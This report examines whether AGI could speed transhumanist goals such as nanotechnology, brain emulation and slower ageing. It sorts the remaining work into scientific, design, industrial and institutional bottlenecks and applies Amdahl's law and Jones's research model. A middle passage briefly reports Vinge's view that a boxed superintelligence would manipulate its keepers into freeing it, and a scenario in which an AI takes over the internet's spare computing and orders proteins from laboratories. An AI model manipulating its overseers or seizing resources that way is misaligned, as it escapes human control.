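# Using AGI to develop transhumanist technologies: which goals are plausible targets

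## What is proposed, and where the idea comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Since the 1960s, writers have expected that whoever had such a system would use it on problems that human engineers have not solved. Many of the problems they had in mind belong to transhumanist technology, which is meant to change basic limits of the human condition, such as lifespan, intelligence or dependence on a biological body. Some of these writers forecast this use of AGI and others recommend planning for it, though a single text often mixes the two.

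Cognitive work covers reading, calculating, programming, designing machines and planning experiments. It does not cover carrying out the experiments or running a factory, for which an AGI would need robots or people. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Older texts and some AI companies use other terms for it. A speaker in an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, said that Sam Altman of OpenAI talks about building superintelligence in the next few years, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic means much the same thing by "powerful AI". The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters here because people often repeat forecasts about superintelligence as if they were about AGI.

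The goals that come up most often are these:

- Atomically precise manufacturing, or making large products with control over where each atom is bonded. The older name is molecular nanotechnology.
- Whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal dynamics. Popular writing calls this "uploading".
- Slower ageing, through treatments that delay or reverse the bodily decline that comes with age.
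- Higher human intelligence, by genetic, medical or other biological means.
- Brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it.
- Revival after cryopreservation, meaning the restoration to life of people whose bodies or brains someone has stored at very low temperature after their legal death.

Unlike the other goals, atomically precise manufacturing is a way of making things and does not by itself change anyone's body or mind. It belongs on the list because many advocates expect it to lead to the other goals. They expect the AI to invent nanotechnology, which would then repair cells.

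### From the "last invention" to the Singularity

The best-known early version of the idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to control it.

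Good's premises concern only intellectual activities, so his conclusion goes further than they support. If a machine is better than humans at every intellectual task, humans need not do the designing. But an invention also has to be built and tested, sometimes after new measurements have been made, and Good's argument gives no way to estimate how long that takes.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects by placing reactive molecules one after another. He expected machine intelligence, in the form of automated engineering, to bring assemblers sooner and then to exploit them much faster than human designers could. He also distinguished "technical AI", which deals with the physical world, from "social AI", which deals with people. On that view, a system could be superb at designing machines without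 resembling a person.

Drexler's own dates have not held up well. A reader commenting on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recalls that Drexler came last among seven futurists who made thirty-year predictions in 1995, having forecast complete assemblers, uploaded minds and the revival of cryopreserved people by 2026. This account is second-hand, and it counts against his timing more than against the physics of his machines. Drexler's main method was exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out whether a machine that cannot yet be built would work. Such work need not include a date. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, points to two successes of the method. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space, and Arthur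 C. Clarke described worldwide communication by satellite about 19 years before it was used. Epoch AI concedes that it picked these cases because they support its point, and that the full list of failed attempts might look much worse.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a name that stuck, and described it as a point at which existing models of the future stop being useful. He reasoned that progress would be much faster once a greater intelligence drove it, and that developments people had thought a million years away might come within a century.

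His best support for this was an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design through the survival or death of the animals that have it. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection does. By the same logic, a mind that ran such trials even faster would surpass humans as humans surpassed other animals. The analogy works for problems whose rules the thinker already knows. An engineer can test a bridge in her head, or on a computer, because earlier people measured the strength of steel. If nobody has made the measurements a trial depends on, thinking faster can't replace them.

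Vinge also distinguished two meanings of "smarter than human". Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind running at a higher speed. Strong superhumanity is a mind of a different quality. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run very fast, would produce any human insight. He noticed that most speculation about superintelligence describes the weak kind. That is still true of much of the literature, partly because nobody knows how to reason about the strong kind.

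By the later 1990s some writers had turned the expectation into advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, was then an enthusiast. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced a web essay whose "Interim Meaning of Life" was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. Others in the movement described what the first days might look like. In one scenario a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how to design artificial proteins a few hours later. It then sends rush orders to a dozen laboratories that synthesise custom proteins. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, and once mixed they assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

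Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, quotes that scenario in The Technium's *Thinkism* to attack it. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. He argues that if a smarter-than-human AI appeared on the internet one day in 2045, not much would happen the day after. Nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading the existing papers, however well they read, because the papers do not contain the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster mind does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulation is of limited help because people have to check a simulated cell against real cells, which also takes time.

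This seems right as a reply to the two-day scenario, at least for anything that depends on unknown biology. It is a much weaker reply to anyone who expects the work to take a few years, because Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, without giving a figure. His examples also come mostly from ageing and particle physics, where what is missing is plainly factual knowledge. He lists "personal nanotechnology" alongside immortality, but someone could hold that nanotechnology mainly lacks a worked-out design, which thinking would do much to supply. Whether a goal mainly lacks facts or a design has to be settled separately for each one.

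Current defenders of the strong view accept some of this. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* is part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. It presents living organisms as working examples of nanometre-scale engineering and as a guide to what smarter-than-human AIs could achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such AIs to think at least 10,000 times faster than humans on existing hardware, but grant that the AIs would have to spend some time on physical tests. At that speed, a century of thought would take less than four days, but a five-year study of ageing in monkeys would still take five years unless the AI found a way to do without it.

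### Three versions of the proposal

The broadest version of the idea is to use AGI to speed up research in general. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, takes this view in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (2026). She sees a pretty good chance that AI will bring "10,000 years of progress rather than 25 years of progress" by 2050. Nobody has to choose a goal in this version, because all research speeds up. Some fields would speed up more than others, though, if Amodei is right that physical experiments, missing data and human institutions limit even a very intelligent system.

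A narrower version of the idea is to give an AGI one engineering task, chosen for a strategic purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that studies how to control advanced AI, built its 2017 strategy around a task whose result would help prevent anyone else from releasing a dangerous AI. The system would be a task-directed AGI, built to carry out bounded tasks given by its operators rather than to pursue open-ended goals.

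Other people conclude that humans should leave these problems alone until AGI exists. They argue that if an AGI will do in a year what would take human researchers fifty, money spent on the problems today is mostly wasted, and people should work on AGI instead. Yudkowsky's 1996 slogan comes close to this view, though the same announcement offered a practical guide to raising human intelligence with the technology of the time.

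These three ideas need different evidence. AGI could speed up research in general and still leave a particular goal out of reach for decades. Someone who picks a single task for it has to know how hard that task is and whether the system will do it as asked. Drexler thought that people could hold a superhuman machine within rules or physical confinement and use its results safely after examining them. Vinge answered that a mind a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free. The advice to wait for AGI is the most vulnerable of the three, because it fails if AGI comes late, or if AGI comes soon but the goal depends on slow experiments that someone could have started already. As a precaution against this kind of error, Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who expects the Singularity by 2045, was taking 250 pills a day to live long enough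 to see it, according to The Technium.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

In October 2026 the strongest AI systems write and test software, solve research-level problems in mathematics and work for hours at a stretch on assigned tasks. People disagree about whether any of them counts as AGI, partly because they define the term differently. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls the debate unproductive and proposes another milestone, an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, which she considers plausible within five to ten years. This is a higher bar than the usual definitions of AGI, since such a population would have to make its own chips and generate its own power. Forecasts differ widely even among people who follow the field closely. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting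 AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at around 6%, after making the definition precise enough to test. Cotra observes in the same interview that many other people still expect the next 25 or 50 years to go much like the last.

### The strong claim

Cotra also made the forecast that most needs testing. In the passage that Epoch AI quotes, she expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technologies much faster than humans could and develop still more powerful successors. "A year or two into this process", she writes, they will probably have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology".

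Epoch AI splits the argument for this into two steps. First, once AIs do all of AI research, they quickly improve far beyond present human experts. Second, with enough of these AIs at work, the technologies arrive within a couple of years. Epoch AI finds the first step quite plausible, based on its own and others' empirical work. The second step assumes that a shortage of extremely able workers is the main obstacle to nanotechnology or starships, and hardly anyone has checked this assumption. Forecasts of economic growth do not settle the question either, because world output could rise a hundredfold and still leave it unclear whether anyone could emulate a brain.

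Its remedy is to take one technology at a time, define it concretely, write down assumptions about the AIs, and only then estimate how long the work would take or what resources it would use. The assumptions might be that each AI can replace a remote worker and runs on a single H100, a processor widely used in data centres. They should also cover how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machinery they can operate.

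Epoch AI sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do by considering a billion AIs, each as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If they could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs surely could too. This answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves, because the argument doesn't require modeling the smarter AIs. If the billion expert-level AIs failed, a superintelligence might still succeed by a route no expert would have found, so their failure would show at most which extra ability it would need.

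Cotra's forecast of a year or two starts when the superhuman population is already at work, so it excludes the time needed to get from the first AGI to that point. She calls the result likely. The meaning of "develop" is unclear in the passage. It could mean a design that survives checking, a single working device in a laboratory, or an industry that makes products by the tonne. A year or two is a far bolder estimate for the industry than for the design.

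## Sorting the remaining work into scientific, design, industrial and institutional

Nobody can estimate how long a technology will take to develop until its proposer has said what the finished product would be. It helps to restate the goal as a deliverable that an outsider could see succeed or fail. For example, "defeat ageing" could become "a drug that, started in middle age, lengthens the healthy life of monkeys by a fifth". A trial could show that such a drug doesn't work. Epoch AI gives the example of a self-replicating interstellar probe that can land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. A probe that reached the star but needed spare chips from Earth would count as a failure.

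Once the deliverable is clear, the next steps are to ask whether known physics allows it, list what is missing, and decide what kind of obstacle each missing item is.

### Whether known physics allows it

Existing organisms show that some goals are physically possible. Living cells build molecules with molecular machinery, so machinery of that size is possible. Bowhead whales can live for about two hundred years, so a mammal's body can last that long. But these examples are proof only of what already exists. Cells work in water, with soft parts that heat constantly jostles, so they provide little evidence about the stiff machines that Drexler proposed. The whale shows that evolution can produce a long-lived mammal from an egg, but not that a doctor can do anything for a person who is already sixty.

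Exploratory engineering can sometimes show that a technology is possible when nature offers no example of it. Tsiolkovsky did this for rockets in 1903 with an equation in which the speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so (ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb) the rocket must weigh about 12 tonnes at launch for every tonne that escapes. With gunpowder, which gives an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second at best, it must weigh more than 70,000 tonnes. No plausible error in the inputs could close a gap that wide, so the conclusion was safe decades before anyone could build the rocket. Engineers still had to work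 out the pumps, cooling and guidance, and the equation could not be used to predict how long that would take.

### Four kinds of bottleneck and two questions

Most goals that physics allows have several obstacles at once, so the sorting applies to each item on the list of missing things and not to the goal as a whole. There are four kinds:

- A scientific bottleneck is a fact about the world that nobody knows and that someone usually has to measure.
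- At a design bottleneck, people know the principles but nobody has worked out a design that uses them. Spaceflight was in this position after Tsiolkovsky.
- At an industrial bottleneck, engineers have the design but lack the machines, materials, energy or labour to carry it out at the needed scale.
- An institutional bottleneck is a wait for approval, trials, funding or consent.

We can sort most of the remaining work by asking what would remain if we already had a perfect blueprint, and what would remain if factories and instruments were free.

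| Kind of bottleneck | Does it remain with a perfect blueprint? | Does it remain with free factories and instruments? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific | No | Yes if the experiment is slow; no if only the instrument was missing |
| Design | No | Yes |
| Industrial | Yes | No |
| Institutional | Yes | Yes |

A perfect blueprint would remove both the scientific and the design items, so a further test is needed to separate them. The bottleneck is one of design if a brilliant engineer with access to every measurement ever recorded, but no laboratory, could finish the job given enough time. It is scientific if she would eventually have to measure something new. AGI is first of all a very large supply of such engineers, so this distinction matters a great deal.

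### Trying the questions on the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a good test because its financial records survive. About nine tenths of the money is usually said to have gone on plants and fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that explode, and the figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* support this. The project spent $1.89 billion, in the money of the time, up to the end of 1945. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took 63% of it, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took 21%. Raw materials and heavy-water plants bring the share to 90%.

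The historian Alex Wellerstein counts more narrowly in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), attributing some 80% of the spending to the plants that produced fissile material and 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. On either count, most of the money would still have had to be spent if a perfect blueprint had arrived in 1942. Germany's experience also shows the importance of industrial work. According to Wellerstein, its physicists were not far behind in their understanding, but the country never came close to an industrial programme.

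Still, the nine-tenths figure somewhat overstates the industrial share, because part of the money was spent on alternatives when no one knew which methods would work. Oak Ridge had three enrichment plants, each using a different method, and the electromagnetic plant alone cost a quarter of the whole budget. The heavy-water plants were a backup in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors. With a perfect blueprint, the general in charge would have known which methods to choose and might have left the others out.

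Even with free factories and unlimited uranium and plutonium on the first day, the physicists would still have had to design a bomb. That work took a small share of the money but more than two years, from the opening of Los Alamos in 1943 to the first test in July 1945. The cost of each part is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes.

Scientific and industrial work also delayed each other. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham calculated how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. Their answer was well under a tenth of the true amount, largely because they had to guess how readily the nucleus splits. Physicists at Los Alamos had no reactor-made plutonium to measure until 1944, so they discovered only then that it would not work in the simpler of their two planned bomb designs.

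### Trying them on protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. For decades biologists had to find each shape by experiment, often by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them. This could take years for a single protein. Reading the order of the amino acids was much easier, and laboratory work in the 1960s had suggested that for many proteins the order alone determines the shape. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, predicted most of the shapes in a blind test about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

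AlphaFold can often predict a new protein's shape without anyone measuring it, but it was trained on well over 100,000 shapes that experimenters had measured and deposited in a public archive since 1971. In 1971 the same program would have had almost nothing to train on. By 2020 the archive held enough shapes that predicting new ones had changed from a scientific problem into a design problem.

A perfect blueprint for a drug requires knowing far more than the shape of the protein the drug should attach to. It also requires knowing whether attaching to that protein helps the patient and what else the drug does in the body. AlphaFold's success in predicting protein shapes did not bring researchers closer to answering those questions.

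### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei uses the economic concept of marginal returns to describe what limits a project once intelligence is plentiful. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding one more unit of it while other inputs stay fixed. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking of any task "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

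He has in mind a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at ten to a hundred times human speed, runs as millions of copies and can direct laboratory equipment or people. He thinks such a system would neither transform the world within days nor add very little, and he lists five things that could limit it.

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the result of the last.
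- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and being superintelligent might not help them much beyond getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, tiny errors grow so fast that even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
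- Constraints from humans. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow down even inventions that work well, and Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable.

The list fits the four kinds of bottleneck fairly well. Missing data is a scientific bottleneck, human constraints are institutional, and the speed of the outside world is both scientific and industrial because it affects experiments and factories. Physical law and intrinsic complexity belong to the earlier question of whether the deliverable is possible. If a goal depends on predicting a chaotic system years ahead, no amount of work will achieve it, and the proposer has to choose a different deliverable. Design is not on the list, presumably because intelligence removes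 that obstacle most directly.

Amodei adds that these limits can loosen over time. An AI might learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or help reform the clinical trial system. A label such as "scientific" therefore describes a current obstacle, which someone may later find a way around.

Several LessWrong commenters thought Amodei's essay made the limits too firm. One doubted that anyone could be confident these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided, when AIs would put in many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has spent on any topic. Another suggested that even human-like robots could make experiments at least ten times faster than working through people. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and will eventually be so capable that it will be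 pointless to calculate what it can't do.

These critics have a point against anyone who treats the limits as permanent. But expecting a way round an obstacle does not remove it. Someone who expects an AI to make animal studies unnecessary can say what it would measure instead, and that measurement is then added to the list of remaining work.

### The thinkism dispute

In his "thinkism" essay, published in The Technium in late 2008, Kelly claims that most of the work remaining before humans reach the great transhumanist goals is what this report calls scientific. He argues that no AI could come up with a working fusion reactor in a day by contemplating the records of every nuclear fission experiment, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly later argued in The Technium that there was no evidence for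 the assumptions behind predictions that superhuman AI will arrive soon. His thinkism objection doesn't depend on that, because he argues that even a superhuman AI would need experimental data.

The fullest reply, *Think Twice* (2013), argues in part that people draw far less from what they already know than they could. The Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. Craftsmen were shaping lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but the microscope came more than two thousand years later. Amodei's modern example is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He also suggests signs that a discovery was limited by ingenuity: the same few people make such discoveries repeatedly, the discovery could have come years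 earlier, and the project was small and cheap.

These cases show that a design bottleneck can go unnoticed for a very long time. We can't tell from them how common this is, because nobody lists the times when people thought hard about a problem and found that they needed a measurement they didn't have.

*Think Twice* also cites a study in which half the people recognised Napoleon from a picture of only 42 pixels. This is weaker support than it seems, because they had seen Napoleon many times before and only had to pick him out from faces they remembered. A learner with a large store of old data can infer a lot from a little new data. AlphaFold has such a store, but a biologist studying an unknown cause of ageing may not.

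Yudkowsky took the argument to its extreme in *That Alien Message*, a short story from 2008. In a passage that the blogger titotal quotes and sets out to test, he claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though only as a hypothesis and perhaps not the leading one. That qualification matters because, for an apple near the ground, Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by about one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can detect. The superintelligence might think of both theories but have no way to choose between them. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* makes a similar objection to hopes of rapid self-improvement, arguing that better use of data cannot help where the relevant data does not exist.

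The more practical part of *Think Twice* proposes that an AI could run experiments faster, with less material and many at a time, and above all choose them better, so that ten experiments might reveal what a less capable mind would need a thousand to find. Some of this already happens. One automated system tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Running tests in parallel saves an enormous amount of time when researchers want to know which of many compounds affects a cell, but it doesn't shorten a test of whether one compound keeps a monkey healthy for twenty years.

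Windows on Theory's *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) makes a more modest case in reply to the AI researcher François Chollet. It agrees with him that individuals rarely owe their influence to intelligence alone, but argues that a larger and faster population of even average humans would make discoveries sooner. Kelly would probably accept that claim.

Events since 2008 do not clearly favour either side. AI systems well short of AGI have solved much of the protein problem in the two-day scenario that Kelly mocked, which counts against anyone who thought solving it would take decades more laboratory work. But no one has built the scenario's self-assembling nanodevice.

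### What simulation can replace

If an AI could run experiments inside a computer, Kelly's objection would lose most of its force. *Think Twice* argues that once a computer can simulate a process, a fast mind can study it at millions of times its natural speed, though it accepts that someone must first check the model against reality. This argument is strongest for chemistry. Since 1926, physicists have known the equation that governs electrons in molecules, which in principle determines which bonds form, how strong they are and how fast reactions go.

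The difficulty is the size of the calculation. A computer can describe one electron by storing a number for each point on a grid. A grid with ten points along each of three directions takes 1,000 numbers. But electrons repel one another, so an exact description has to cover every combination of their positions, which takes 10 to the power 3N numbers for N electrons. A water molecule has ten electrons and would need 10 to the power 30 numbers, far more than all the world's computers can store. Chemists have much better methods than a grid, but the computation needed for exact answers still grows roughly exponentially with the number of electrons.

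They therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, tracks only the average density of electrons at each point, and in its standard form its computing time grows with the cube of the molecule's size. For a more accurate method called coupled cluster, computing time grows with about the seventh power. Making a molecule ten times as large therefore multiplies the computing time by a thousand in the first method and by about ten million in the second. Shortcuts for large molecules whose distant parts barely affect one another reduce this time considerably, but they introduce errors of their own.

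Small errors in the energy needed to start a reaction matter because the reaction's speed depends exponentially on that energy. At room temperature, an error of 5.7 kilojoules per mole, less than 2% of the strength of an ordinary carbon-carbon bond, changes the predicted speed tenfold. Density functional theory is often off by 10 to 20 kilojoules per mole, which can make the predicted speed wrong by a factor of about fifty to a few thousand.

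Calculation predicts well the shapes of small molecules, the strengths of their bonds, and the properties of solids made of one small repeating unit, such as diamond. It is much less dependable for clusters of metal atoms like those inside many enzymes, and for large, flexible molecules in water.

A simulation that follows the motion of atoms also has to advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, because atoms vibrate so quickly. Simulating one second requires 10^15 steps, which would take more than thirty years at a million steps per second. Extra computers don't help much, because each step depends on the one before. Simulating a process this slow therefore takes far longer than the process itself, unless someone finds a coarser model that needs far fewer steps and still gives the right answer.

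A superintelligence might find such models, and quantum computers might simulate electrons without the exponential growth in computation. Either advance would turn more of chemistry into design work, but it would help less with the biology of ageing, because a simulation of a cell has to start from measurements of which molecules real cells contain, how many of each, and where. Proposals to rely on simulation are therefore much stronger for a small, stiff machine whose every atom the designer has chosen than for a tissue that evolved.

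### Exploratory engineering with AI added

In the July 2026 *Gradient Updates* post on Epoch AI's three recommended steps (define, assume, estimate), Denain and Ho also suggest varying the assumptions about the AIs. For example, one could estimate how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with many AIs that match human abilities at human speed, and how much sooner if they worked a hundred times faster. Comparing the estimates also helps sort the remaining work, because if the extra speed makes little difference, thinking was not what held the project up.

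Denain and Ho argue that most of the research said to have already done this work measures something else. Economists, for example, forecast growth in output. Others cite fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, as proof that physical things can multiply quickly, though this may not apply to machines. The closest work is older exploratory engineering. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for example, took a 1980s design for a replicating probe, added a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. Such studies usually make no definite claims about AI. Denain and Ho know of only one public exception, Damon Binder's work on how fast an economy with abundant robot labour could expand its solar power.

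Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for this method to work. Denain and Ho point to the successes of Tsiolkovsky and Clarke, and add that their own task is in some ways easier than forecasting because it is more about finding a plausible route than naming a date. This reply supports the method as Tsiolkovsky used it, but gives less support to the third step, estimating how long the AIs would take, for which the rocket equation offers no precedent. They answer the remaining objection, that nobody can model a superintelligence, by pointing to the billion expert-level AIs already described.

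### Common sorting mistakes

People often classify industrial work as science, and the atomic bomb is the standard example. Wellerstein suggests two reasons. Stories about physicists racing to solve puzzles are more fun than stories about constructing very large buildings, and the physics was the easiest part to declassify, so official accounts were full of it and left out the metallurgy and the details of the plants. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, but that scientists alone could not have built it. A proposal that makes this mistake explains the scientific principle at length but gives no tonnages, power demand or list of machines.

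AI enthusiasts are more likely to mistake a lack of data for a problem that reasoning alone can solve. This mistake is evident when a proposal relies on a smarter system to decide between two explanations that both fit all existing measurements, or when a plan includes many AI researchers but no experiments.

Sceptics tend to make the opposite mistake of assuming that a problem needs new facts when it needs a design. In 2010, the archive of known protein structures that later made it possible to predict unfamiliar ones was already growing, yet a careful biologist could have said that only laboratory work would reveal them. Before calling a problem scientific, it is worth checking whether anyone has tried to solve it with existing data, and how close they came.

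Clinical trials are hard to classify for a different reason. A ten-year trial includes both years of waiting for biological effects and a good deal of paperwork. To separate them, one can estimate how long the trial would take if regulators approved it immediately and volunteers were already available. That time is scientific, and changing the rules won't reduce it without a different way of measuring the result.

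Someone who gives a whole goal a single label, such as calling brain emulation "a data problem" or nanotechnology "just engineering", has probably found only the first bottleneck. The atomic bomb required measurements, a design and a national network of factories, and a 1940 timeline that counted only one of these would have been wrong by years.

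## Estimating how much an AGI would shorten the research

Once a proposer has sorted the remaining work, she can estimate how much sooner an AGI would finish it. She needs to know what share of the programme's time goes on thinking, how much faster the AGI would think, and how much experimental time it could save by choosing experiments better. A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law combines the first two numbers. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. The same reasoning applies to research:

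S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of time spent on thinking, s is how many times faster the thinking becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole programme goes.

In a 20-year programme that is 60% thinking, thinking takes 12 years and experiments take 8. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the 12 years shrink to about six weeks. The experiments still take 8 years, so the programme takes about 8.1 years and S is about 2.5. If the AGI also chooses its experiments so well that they take a quarter of the time, the programme takes about 2.1 years, more than nine times faster than the original.

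The second gain matters more because, after the first, nearly all the remaining time is experimental. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another six weeks, whereas halving the experimental time would save four years. Vinge's "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed, mainly raises s. Needing fewer experiments also takes good judgement about which ones to run.

The answer depends heavily on p, as the same 20-year programme shows with three different values:

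| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 100 times faster | Experimental time also cut to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 60% | 8.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 90% | 2.2 years | 0.7 years |

Only thinking that delays the next step belongs in p, so estimating p from working hours can easily give the wrong value. A biologist may spend most of her day reading and writing while her cells grow, but if the next step has to wait for the cells, reading faster won't bring it forward. Waiting for permits or funding belongs in the other part, with the experiments.

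A claim that an AGI would cut experimental time to a quarter needs its own support. One way to check it is to list the experiments in a similar past programme and identify which ones the final result depended on. This method overestimates the possible saving, because some dead ends looked promising until somebody tried them. If skipping all the other experiments would still have saved only half the experimental time, a forecast of a three-quarters saving depends on a new kind of experiment, and its author should say what that is.

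### The serial floor

Some experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished, because its result determines what to do next. The programme must take at least as long as the longest chain of such experiments. In the example above, better choices left two years of experiments. If the longest chain is four experiments of six months each, the minimum is also two years. If the problem needs a chain of eight, then however clever the AGI is, the minimum is four years and the estimate of 2.1 years is impossible.

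Running experiments in parallel works best when researchers can list them all in advance, but it can also shorten, up to a point, a series in which each result determines the next experiment. Suppose a programme needs ten such experiments in a row, each with two possible results. A laboratory with enough money could run the first experiment and both of the experiments that might follow it at the same time. By repeating this, it would finish in five rounds instead of ten, but would run 15 experiments instead of 10. To finish in a single round, it would have to run every experiment that could come up, a total of 1,023. With ten possible results at each step, the total would exceed a billion.

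Looking one step ahead therefore takes few resources, but going all the way is usually impractical. Looking ahead also works only if someone can list the possible results beforehand and the later experiment doesn't need something the earlier one produces, such as a new strain of mice.

The other way to reduce the minimum research time is to shorten each experiment, for example by measuring an early sign that predicts the final result. But researchers first have to show that the sign does predict the result, and for a slow process that can take as long as the original experiment.

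### Jones's model of research with AI

Amdahl's law treats a programme as two blocks of time, but a laboratory can also move money to whatever is slowing it down. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) includes this in a model to quantify Amodei's question of how much being smarter helps.

Jones treats research as a large set of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an instrument and analysing the data. People can do all of them and machines can do some. The laboratory gives each task to whichever does it more cheaply, then divides its budget to make the fastest progress. How much AI helps depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much slow tasks hold back the rest.

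The last of these is the bottleneck parameter, θ (theta), which sets the kind of average used to combine the tasks' results. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so improving one task without limit raises the combined result without limit. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which the smallest values count most. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one improves without limit, their harmonic mean never rises above 2. Amdahl's law also uses a harmonic mean.

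In the United States and other rich countries, about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely productive at everything this third is spent on, progress at θ = −1 would be 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law with p at one third gives only 1.5, because it leaves out the money saved. The laboratory no longer has to pay for those tasks, so it can put 1.5 times as much money into the others, and 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25. This extra gain disappears where the remaining step is a wait that money can't shorten.

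Even 2.25 is too high, since much of that third pays for buildings, materials and instruments such as microscopes. If AI can do only half of what that third pays for, progress would be 1.44 times as fast even if AI were infinitely productive at that half.

Much larger gains become possible when AI takes over tasks that people do now, and the share of tasks it can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. In Jones's main example, even with infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of the human tasks makes progress at most 4 times as fast, while automating 90% makes it at most 225 times as fast. A tenfold gain is impossible until AI has taken over about half the human tasks. If it takes over 60%, a tenfold gain also requires machines to become about 100 times as productive as they were at the start, but if it takes over 80%, about 10 times is enough.

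In this model, an AGI would leave mostly the hands-on work that neither it nor its robots can do. Jones expects superintelligence to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) uses a similar model but treats human judgement as indispensable for some tasks, especially where data are sparse. This may be reasonable for present tools, but an AGI would by definition have most of that judgement.

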